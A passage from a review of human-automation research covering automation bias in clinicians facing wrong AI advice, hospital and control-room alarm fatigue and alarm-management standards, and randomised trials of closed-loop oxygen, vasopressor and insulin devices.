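Of the students using the simplest aid, 43% followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% of those whose aid also listed actions and 36% of those using the most automated one. These differences were not significant, but with 14 students in each group, only a very large difference would have been. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that more automation makes it harder for people to take over after a breakdown, but none that it makes them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

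Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the aids in each experiment by how much of the work each one did, then compared that ranking with the results using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tau averaged 0.51 for performance while the automation worked and −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people took over by hand. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Workload and situation awareness both tended to fall as the degree of automation rose.

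The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments that compared aids that only give information with aids that also choose or carry out actions. Tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these experiments, and the meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in choosing actions where they may have to take over. But only two of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, the Berlin spacecraft experiment with three aids and the Berlin spacecraft experiment on sleep loss. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a small but consistent slowdown can produce the same value as a disaster. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

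Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews worked in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, using a computerised procedure system that automated varying amounts of the work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation instead of falling as predicted, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued, in an exchange with David Kaber, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and that nobody can reliably deduce from general models how people will perform in them.

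Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the procedure system never failed. The failure was a valve that did not close, and an aid that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also pointed out that the test of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, but in a failure operators need to know the current values. The study could not show a trade-off because it did not measure routine performance. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as the automation increased.

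The objection about the valve matters less to a plant designer, who wants to know whether a crew using an automated procedure will notice a fault in the equipment. The study's small size is a more serious problem, because failing to find an effect with eight crews is weak evidence that there is none. Every crew also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so the later ones can hardly have surprised them. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the trade-off applies to complex work.

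In a simulated air-traffic task with 192 participants, the kind of help seemed to matter as well as the amount. One aid highlighted aircraft that were on course to come too close and left people to separate them, while a more automated aid separated them itself. The automation failed once for each participant. Missed conflicts were 42 percentage points more common when the highlighting failed than when the more automated aid failed, among people who had only that one aid. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the lumberjack effect. People apparently relied on the highlighting and stopped looking elsewhere.

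When only the more automated aid failed, people who also had the highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without it, and their miss rate was eight percentage points lower. When both aids failed together, their miss rate was 15 points higher than that of people who had never had the highlighting. A simple aid can therefore be a useful check on a more powerful one, but only if the same fault does not disable both.

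### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

In the best-known experiment on experts, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. These figures do not show whether the very experienced radiologists were better at resisting the advice or would have read those mammograms more accurately than the inexperienced ones even without it.

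Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, make the missing comparison for a different task. They showed 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums, each for 30 seconds, and asked whether the ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, each with a diagnosis that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI's. These diagnoses were right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

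| Clinical experience | Accuracy on the three photographs without AI | Accuracy with wrong advice | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

Hedman and colleagues found that, by their measure, the AI misled less experienced doctors more often. When its advice was wrong, students lost about half their right answers, while the most experienced doctors lost just over a third. But accuracy fell by a similar number of points in every group. The most experienced doctors did better under wrong advice mainly because they were more accurate to begin with.

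Participants were also poor at separating good advice from bad, according to the published counts. They ended with the right answer 51% of the time when their unaided answer was wrong and the AI was right, and with a wrong answer 54% of the time when their unaided answer was right and the AI was wrong. Some of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, because participants also abandoned 9% of the right answers that the AI agreed with. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the AI gave only three wrong diagnoses, all on photographs that people found hard anyway. Overall, the AI still raised participants' accuracy from 64% to 75%.

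In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with AI recommendations that were right in ten cases and wrong in 11. The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. They reported trusting the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust could therefore misjudge what they will do.

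Under the earlier override formula, reversing decisions at these rates would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The AI in this experiment was wrong in more than half the cases. Clinicians would probably reject fewer recommendations from a better system, but they might also catch fewer of its errors. The calculation also favors clinicians by counting every rejection of wrong advice as a correct decision.

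Doctors may also make little use of advice that would help them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 92%. An open-ended case, unlike a photograph with three possible labels, requires the physician to decide what to ask the model and what to do with a long answer.

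This result complicates Macnamara's (2026) argument that people may be especially susceptible to bias from AI. Macnamara points out that early research on automation bias used simple systems with fixed rules, whereas many AI systems adapt to new inputs and imitate expert judgement. This difference is a good reason not to apply the old error rates to AI, but it does not show that the rates for AI are higher. Sánchez rates the evidence that wrong AI advice harms clinicians' accuracy as weaker than the evidence that AI improves detection, because the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

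Commission errors can also remain after automation greatly improves accuracy. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or less than 2% of all readings, to automation bias. A supervisor of such a system has to find those few mistakes without overriding the many correct readings.

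### Remedies and what they cost in time

Letting people see the aid fail has the best experimental support. In the second spacecraft experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The difference was only just statistically significant, and would not have been if the numbers had been three and eight.

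The data on checking support the result. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen the early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for the others. The first group's trust recovered gradually over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. They did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis, so the main drawback was the time spent on one staged failure. It is not clear from the experiment whether the benefit lasts for months. Plant managers would have to stage further failures in refresher training to find out.

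Telling people that a system can fail has a much weaker effect. Every student in these experiments had received that warning. Sánchez also reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Such training may reduce errors somewhat, but it takes hours.

Displaying the machine's confidence adds little time, about a second to read a number. In the signal-detection model, an aid that shows how strong its evidence is can help much more than one that gives just a verdict, but only if it is less confident when it is wrong. The fictitious AI in the eardrum study displayed a probability for each diagnosis. In the three misleading cases it gave the highest probability to a wrong diagnosis, and accuracy fell in every group. The experiment shows that a confidence display offers little protection against confident mistakes, but Hedman and colleagues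 did not test the same advice without probabilities, so we can't tell whether the display helped or hurt.

In the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), people performed better with explained AI advice than with no support, but the explanations added only a small gain over the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller.

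Reading an explanation also takes time. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 60 words take 15 seconds. A doctor planning treatment for next week can easily spare that, but it is a quarter of the time available to a nurse with a minute to respond, and longer than the trader with five seconds left has.

Holding people accountable for decisions has not been shown to help in these settings. BrainFacts reports a hiring experiment in which emphasising users' responsibility for the final choice did not reduce the AI's influence. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did help. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians gained or lost ten points for each decision and learned at once whether they had been right, yet they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The experiment had no group without points, so it does not measure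 the incentive's effect.

Reminding people that they are responsible takes only seconds, but it can prevent errors only by changing what they do, and checking more carefully takes time. A reminder may also not help people like the four students who opened every reading but missed what the readings showed, since they probably believed they had already checked.

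## Alarm records from hospitals and control rooms

In the spacecraft simulation, every alarm meant a real fault. Nurses and plant operators hear far more alarms, and most require no action. Patient monitors and control systems log each alarm and often the time someone acknowledges it, so researchers can study this safeguard in everyday work as well as in experiments.

### How few hospital alarms need a response

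For *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected two months of patient-monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. The monitors produced 396,011 alarms, about one every 30 seconds in each of the two larger departments and one every two minutes in the rural one. About 85% were technical alarms, which sound when the monitor loses its signal, for example because an electrode has come loose. The other 56,050 were for abnormal readings, such as low oxygen or a fast heart rate.

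The logs could not show how many of those readings were correct, because checking that requires researchers to watch the patient too. In the 2015 paper *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues did this with up to six small cameras in each room at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the child's condition, and actionable if it was valid and also led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have.

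In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms for clinical conditions were valid but only 12.9% were actionable, so nearly two thirds were valid but needed no action. On an ordinary ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% were actionable, so most were false.

False alarms and true alarms that need no action have different remedies. Better sensors and fresh electrodes can prevent false alarms, but they would have done little about the heart-rate alarms in pediatric intensive care, of which 95% were valid and 1% actionable. The children's heart rates were outside the set limits, so reducing these alarms would have required changing the limits.

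Other estimates of the share of actionable alarms are also low. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, cite studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, put the actionable share in intensive care below 23%. The base-rate calculation predicts a low share when events are rare, even with good detectors.

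Some of the variation arises because studies define actionable alarms differently. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff are expected to intervene to prevent or counteract deterioration, within a time set by the alarm's priority. Klopfenstein and colleagues did not count examining the patient or replacing a slipped sensor as an intervention, whereas Bonafide and colleagues counted a bedside consultation. Bonafide and colleagues also sought out nurses whose patients had the most alarms, so their percentages may not be typical of the hospital.

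### Eleven seconds or ten minutes

Staff in the Swedish departments confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. They took almost 15 minutes or longer to confirm a quarter of the low-severity alarms. Responses slowed only slightly when alarms were more frequent. In the published estimates, an extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with responses less than one second slower for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds slower for low-severity ones.

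The Philadelphia nurses took much longer. Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses took to enter the room or look through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Responses took longer when the same child had recently had many non-actionable alarms.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
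|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times longer after 80 or more non-actionable alarms than after fewer than 30, although the highest-exposure group included only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

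The two studies timed different things. The Swedish study counted an alarm as confirmed when someone dealt with it on the monitor, and that person might already have been standing beside it. Bonafide and colleagues excluded every alarm that sounded while a clinician was in the room, which was 44% of the potentially critical ones. The Swedish departments also had open areas where everyone could hear the alarms, while the Philadelphia nurses had to stop what they were doing and walk to a room.

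The studies also measured exposure to alarms differently. Johansson and colleagues counted alarms per hour and did not know how many each nurse had heard. Bonafide and colleagues counted each child's non-actionable alarms. A nurse who has answered 80 non-actionable alarms from one child has good reason to doubt that child's next alarm, but a busy hour in an emergency department doesn't justify doubting the alarm of a patient who has just arrived.

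Alarm fatigue occurs when staff become desensitised to alarms and respond late, inadequately or not at all. The Philadelphia results are consistent with alarm fatigue but do not establish it, because the sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A nurse busy with another patient would also respond slowly. Some of the slowing may have been sensible, since a supervisor who weighs the odds correctly will respond less readily to an alarm that is usually wrong.

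A larger video study by the same group, published in 2017, gives some support to both explanations. It covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which less than 1% were actionable (AHRQ PSNet, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, 2017). The typical response took 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average (HealthDay, *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time*, 2017), so they can evidently tell some urgent alarms from the rest. They also responded faster early in a shift and when they had only one patient (Fierce Healthcare, *Alarm fatigue*), which suggests that tiredness and workload matter too.

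In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied how nurses choose which alarms to answer. They filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch neonatal unit where nurses received every critical alarm on a handheld device. When no nurse was in the room, one entered within 90 seconds for only 26% of these alarms. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, and the odds of a response rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses also came sooner for clinically unstable infants. The nurses seem to have waited to see whether an alarm would stop by itself, as it usually did.

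However, waiting uses up the available time. Joshi and colleagues cite research that links episodes of low oxygen longer than 60 seconds with death and disability in very premature infants. The monitor waited ten seconds before it sounded a low-oxygen alarm. When nurses responded to these alarms within 90 seconds, their median response time was 56 seconds. At that median, a nurse arrived 66 seconds after the infant's oxygen first became low, though it may have recovered by then.

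Response times are also weak evidence of whether anyone understood the alarm. A confirmation in the Swedish log shows only that somebody operated the monitor, and a nurse in a Philadelphia doorway may not have worked out what was wrong. The intensive-care study *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as effective only if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of responses that met this standard was 38.9% before the nurses received training and 46.9% afterwards. Silencing an alarm without investigating it counted as ineffective, but it could appear in a log as a very fast response.

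In interviews with 20 of the Swedish staff, almost everyone thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said that when the nurse was away, colleagues might not react because they assumed the alarm was someone else's problem. No one was assigned to watch the central monitors.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Control rooms have numerical benchmarks for alarms. According to VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, the first widely used ones appeared in 1999 in EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users. The US standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 later built on that guide. VanCamp worked for Emerson, which sells control systems, and sat on the ISA committee.

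IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists targets for alarm rates. An operator should receive an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, and two is already "sub-optimal". There should be no more than ten alarms in any ten-minute period. An alarm flood begins when alarms exceed that limit and ends, in EEMUA's definition, with a ten-minute period of fewer than five new alarms. The ISA and IEC target is to spend less than 1% of the time in flood, or about 14 minutes a day.

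Real plants have often been far above these levels. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares average figures from three industries with EEMUA's recommendations.

| | EEMUA | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms still active, on average | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |

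At the power plants' peak rate, a new alarm arrives every 1.7 seconds, hardly enough time to read it. These figures are at least 15 years old, and some plants may have improved since. VanCamp also says peaks above 250 are common in poorly performing systems.

A daily average can hide an alarm flood. An operator who receives 100 alarms in ten minutes and 44 in the rest of the day still averages one every ten minutes. The peak rate and the time spent in flood are therefore better measures of whether alarms will help in an emergency.

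The benchmarks have a weak scientific basis. VanCamp says they come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees and calls for more research on operators. IChemE Safety Centre explains the average target by assuming that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the process recover. But alarms arrive unevenly, so if each one fully occupied the operator for ten minutes, an average of one every ten minutes would create a queue that kept growing. The target makes sense only if the operator can deal with a second alarm while waiting for the process to respond to the first.

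The peak target is also lenient. According to *Chemical Engineering*, operators can perhaps respond to ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time if the alarms are simple, but not for many such periods in a row. Still, Honeywell's *Best Practices in Alarm Management* (2009) reports that some experienced engineers thought neither target was realistic for a working plant.

### Removing alarms and ranking the rest

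Under ISA-18.2, an alarm reports an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. In a process called rationalisation, engineers review a plant's alarms against this definition and should remove any that have no defined response. Reminders and status messages can go to a separate, silent list.

VanCamp describes a common pattern in which ten sources out of thousands produce about 80% of all alarms. Fixing those ten would reduce a petrochemical console's 1,500 alarms a day to 300, still twice EEMUA's recommended average. Many of the most frequent alarms are chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly, often three or more times a minute, because a reading hovers around its limit. A deadband usually stops this. For example, a tank alarm that sounds at 75% might not clear until the level falls below 73%, so small ripples don't set it off again.

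Fixing the most frequent alarms does less to prevent floods, because a flood can consist of alarms that rarely sound in normal operation. A pump that stops unexpectedly can trigger separate alarms for its own failure, low flow and low pressure. VanCamp recommends logic that presents one alarm per fault, and says this requires engineers to study the causes of each alarm.

Priorities show the operator which alarms to handle first but don't reduce the number of alarms. Engineers usually assign them by how bad the consequences would be and how much time the operator has to prevent them. The usual advice is to make about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In a flood of 100 alarms, the operator would then start with about five. This helps only if few alarms really are high priority. VanCamp warns that the high-priority share can grow far too large when engineers rank each alarm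 by what might happen if every later safeguard also failed.

### Suppressing alarms when equipment is idle

A low-flow alarm is meaningless when an operator has deliberately turned the pump off. Plants can suppress alarms according to the operating state, so that expected readings during start-up, shutdown or standby do not fill the screen with alarms. Operators can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. IChemE Safety Centre and VanCamp both describe these methods, but neither reports how far they reduced alarms in a real plant.

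State-based suppression works only if the control system correctly registers the state of the equipment. If it registers a running pump as switched off, it will hide the low-flow alarm when the operator needs it. Suppression also makes some statistics misleading. As VanCamp points out, hiding an alarm that has been active for days shortens the list of active alarms but doesn't fix the underlying fault.

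Engineers can estimate the benefit of new alarm settings before adopting them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests taking the past month's or year's alarms and calculating how many would have sounded under the proposed settings. Hospital researchers have used the same method to test alarm delays and wider limits.

### Waiting before sounding the alarm

In Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management*, researchers applied different alarm settings to more than 150,000 hours of recorded data from ordinary hospital wards. Lowering the blood oxygen limit from 88% to 80% reduced oxygen alarms by 88%. Adding a 15-second delay, so that an alarm sounds only if the low reading lasts that long, removed 71% of the remaining alarms. Together, the two changes would leave three or four of every 100 original alarms.

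This result shows how many alarms would disappear, but not how many patients would be worse off without them. A patient whose oxygen stayed at 82% for an hour would never trigger the new alarm. The delay has a smaller and more predictable drawback, which is that staff have 15 seconds less to respond. That matters little on a ward where nurses typically take ten minutes to arrive, but it is a quarter of the available time in a neonatal unit where harm may begin after a minute of low oxygen.

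In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from 49 premature babies in a Kenyan newborn unit. About 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, although the default settings already included a 15-second delay. Delaying alarms by another 30 seconds might therefore silence most of them, but staff would also learn of serious episodes half a minute later.

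One way to reduce this drawback is to make the delay shorter for worse readings. A children's hospital team set its alarms to sound after 60 seconds at an oxygen level of 80% to 89%, after 15 seconds at 60% to 69%, and immediately below 60%. According to a summary by Philips (2026), which sells patient monitors, median alarms per patient day fell by 75% in intensive care and by 82% in the acute cardiac unit, and the reduction was still 74% after two years.

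### Fitting the limits to the patient

In the Kenyan unit, half of all oxygen readings were outside the default limits of 85% to 96%, with 44.5% above the upper limit and 5.8% below the lower one. The study protocol advised staff to turn off the upper limit for babies who were not receiving extra oxygen, but they did not always do so. So many of the alarms probably came from a limit that did not apply to the baby.

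Tailoring alarm limits does not always reduce the number of alarms. Ferreira and colleagues cite one study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% reduced non-actionable alarms by up to 43%, and another in which total alarms rose after nurses individualised the settings. A rise is not necessarily a failure, because a sicker patient may need tighter limits. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that alarm-management programmes had only a small overall effect on alarm frequency, with large differences between studies.

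Someone also has to update the settings as the patient's condition changes. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* evaluated software that makes nurses aware of alarm trends. Medium-priority alarms for heart rate, breathing and arterial pressure fell significantly, but those for oxygen did not, perhaps because the second measurement period was during influenza season. In *Utilizing Data and Alarm Champions to Enhance Alarm Management* (2024), a children's unit gave selected staff the job of promoting tailored settings. Its alarms fell from 178 to 97 per bed per day over ten years, but much else may have changed in that time.

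Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) tested a much cheaper measure in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*. They placed a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive-care unit and compared its 62 nurses with 53 in other units. After 15 days, average response times in the first unit had fallen by 15% to 23%, depending on the type of alarm. The average for high-priority alarms fell from 13 seconds to 10.

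This trial warrants caution because the researchers did not assign units at random, the nurses knew they were being observed, and the comparison units had no high-priority alarms. For medium-priority alarms in those units, the researchers also reported the same average response time before and after, 56.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 24.6. Two separate days of observation would rarely if ever produce identical figures, so these may not be independent measurements.

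### Sorting alarms with machine learning

Machine learning might separate actionable alarms from the rest without a hand-written rule for each case. van de Ruit (2025) describes it as a promising strategy for children's intensive care, where 87% to 97% of alarms are non-actionable. Training such a system requires a large set of alarms labelled as actionable or not, and Klopfenstein and colleagues knew of no public one. Their Berlin database holds 13.5 million intensive-care alarms, far too many to label by reviewing video by hand, the method the Philadelphia team used.

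Klopfenstein and colleagues therefore wrote rules that label alarms from hospital records. The rules label an alarm actionable if staff increased the patient's breathing support or changed a relevant drug within a set time after it. This method is fast, but it labels an alarm non-actionable if staff should have acted on it and missed it, so a system trained on these labels could learn to silence alarms that people already overlook. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this problem by asking reviewers whether an alarm should have led to action.

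In a control room, software could group the pump's three alarms under one probable cause, which would save the operator time during an alarm flood. But serious upsets are rare, so the software would have few examples to learn from. An operator given the wrong grouping might start working on the wrong fault, and the experiments on wrong diagnoses suggest that many operators would not notice the error in time.

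### Whether fewer alarms make patients safer

One of the best-known hospital programmes combined several of these remedies. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises the work, which Pater and colleagues published in 2020. Over three and a half years, staff in a children's cardiology unit improved electrode care, adjusted limits and delays, turned off default alarms that needed no action and changed who received which alarms. They also silenced the monitors in patients' rooms but kept sending alerts to staff. Initial notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day.

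Those figures count only the first alert that staff received for each alarm. First alerts made up 51% of all notifications at the start and 40% at the end, which implies that total notifications fell from about 139 to 55, or by 60% rather than 68%. The share of nurses who agreed that they could respond quickly and appropriately rose from 32% to 76%, but this was their own opinion. The unit introduced the changes together and had no comparison group, so the results don't show which change helped most.

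Transfers to intensive care and emergency calls did not rise in either this programme or the one with graded delays. That is reassuring about large harms, but such events are too rare in a single unit to rule out smaller ones. Suppose a unit's emergency calls rose by 50%, from 20 in the year before a change to 30 in the year after. A difference at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five even if the true risk had stayed the same.

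Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers rarely assessed patients' outcomes in studies of alarms, and they warn against treating fewer alarms as proof of safer care. Klopfenstein and colleagues report that it is not known whether fewer non-actionable alarms reduce alarm fatigue, partly because a validated questionnaire for measuring fatigue has only recently become available.

*Optimisation of clinical workflow and monitor settings safely reduces alarms* (2020) offers more direct evidence from a neonatal unit. After staff changed the alarm settings and their own routines, infants spent more time with their blood oxygen between 88% and 95%, the unit's target range. Unlike an alarm count, this measure shows whether the babies' condition was better controlled when the monitors were quieter, though it does not measure survival or disability.

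## Clinical studies of closed-loop devices, alerts and overrides

When an infant's oxygen level falls, a monitor alarm prompts a nurse to adjust the supply, while a closed-loop controller adjusts it directly. Hospitals use both kinds of device, and researchers have compared each with ordinary care in randomised trials. Closed-loop devices have kept patients within their target range for much more of the day. Alerts have had smaller and less consistent effects on treatment. It is harder to show that either kind improves survival or prevents complications.

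### Better control without clear clinical benefit

In the SAVE-O2 AI trial, researchers at four US hospitals randomly assigned 300 adults on low-flow oxygen to have it adjusted either by an automatic device or by staff. According to Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026), staff typically checked patients every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards, while the device responded continuously. Patients with the device spent 85% of the time in the target blood oxygen range of 90% to 96%, compared with 63% for patients managed by staff. Most of the gain came from avoiding excess oxygen. Time above the range was 9.2% with the device and 29.1% without it, while time below 88% was 2.0% with the device and 3.6% without it.

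Every patient wore two sensors, one belonging to the device and one connected to the hospital's monitors. The device increased time in range by 28 percentage points according to its own sensor, but by only 14 according to the hospital's. The hospital's independent sensor is the fairer test, because a controller moves its own sensor's reading towards the target even when that reading is wrong.

The trial was too small to show whether better control made patients healthier. Of the 152 patients with the device, 14 developed respiratory failure and four died, compared with 11 and five of the 148 patients without it.

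*Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which measured clinical outcomes in infants born before 28 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,082 infants in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK to manual oxygen control with or without automation. Death or a serious complication of the bowel, lungs or eyes occurred in 39% of infants with automation and 41% of those without it, and 9% of each group died. The difference in the main outcome was not significant, but the results were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds to a 24% increase. The researchers also stopped the trial early because they could not recruit enough infants, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. The *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* includes a second main outcome, death or impaired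 development at two years of age.

Automation may also improve control less in infants than in adults. *Reducing Brain Injury of Preterm Infants in the Delivery Room* describes an earlier trial of 34 preterm infants in which automation raised time in range from 61.4% to 71.2%, less than half the gain in the adult trial. An improvement this small may not change how often infants die or develop complications.

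Closed-loop control of blood pressure has produced larger gains over shorter periods. The controller adjusts a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond when pressure falls, according to *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) found six randomised trials with a total of 215 patients. In the trials that measured these outcomes, time in the target range was 34 percentage points higher with a controller, and time with low pressure was 18 points lower. But most of the trials lasted only for an operation or for two to four hours afterwards. Their results on major complications were compatible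 with anything from an 85% reduction in risk to a more than threefold increase.

The evidence on automated insulin covers much longer periods. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combines seven randomised trials in type 1 diabetes. Control-IQ users spent about 2.8 more hours a day (11.75 percentage points) with their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They gained about as much at night as during the day, so the benefit does not seem to depend on the wearer being awake to supervise. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of 22 points across ten trials with 786 adults.

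Control-IQ did not significantly reduce daytime lows, but another system did better when compared with injections. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month trial of older MiniMed pumps in 142 people whose long-term glucose was already fairly well controlled. Those with a pump spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL than those on injections, a difference of over an hour a day. Low glucose can become dangerous during sleep.

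### What people still had to do

In the trial of 34 preterm infants, nurses still adjusted the oxygen by hand a median of 52 times in 24 hours with the automated controller, or about once every 28 minutes, compared with 77 times without it. The target-range results therefore reflect the combined effect of the controller and the nurses' adjustments.

The same is true of the adult oxygen trial, but the size of the staff's contribution is unknown. Critical Care Reviews notes that the researchers did not report how often clinicians overrode the device or for how long they interrupted it. The device's alarms sounded only in the patient's room, so the hospital's own sensor stayed connected to the central monitors as a separate check. Staff also had to take over if a patient needed more than 15 litres of oxygen a minute.

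One patient in this trial was asleep when the device received a poor sensor signal and raised the oxygen flow to that maximum. The patient then had a nosebleed. The researchers changed the protocol to require humidified oxygen above eight litres a minute. Humidity makes high flow less irritating but does not stop a bad signal from triggering high flow. Limiting how far the flow can rise without confirmation from the second sensor would address the cause, though it could also delay oxygen for a patient who needed it.

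An insulin pump's controller cannot correct the failure if the tube under the skin leaks or comes loose. Glucose rises and the controller increases the dose, but the insulin never reaches the body. These pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so within hours the wearer may develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The wearer or a parent has to realise that the tube has failed and give insulin another way.

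*Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* reports eight cases of ketoacidosis in six trials, seven of them among users of automated systems. Its analysis found a significantly higher rate with automation, but eight cases are weak evidence. If the two groups had been the same size and had equal risks, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The trials were also too small to determine how automation affects severe low glucose.

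*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* found that researchers consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as intended, rather than to the algorithm. That distinction is useful to engineers improving the algorithm, but a hospital choosing a device needs to know how often the whole system fails, including the infusion set and the person who has to notice a problem with it.

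Trials also need to account for periods when the automation is off. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of 26 adults on dialysis who used a fully automated system that did not require them to announce meals. One had a severe episode of low glucose during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running. A trial could attribute that episode to the device or to the manual care that replaced it, and the choice would affect how safe each appeared.

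### From a sepsis score to an antibiotic

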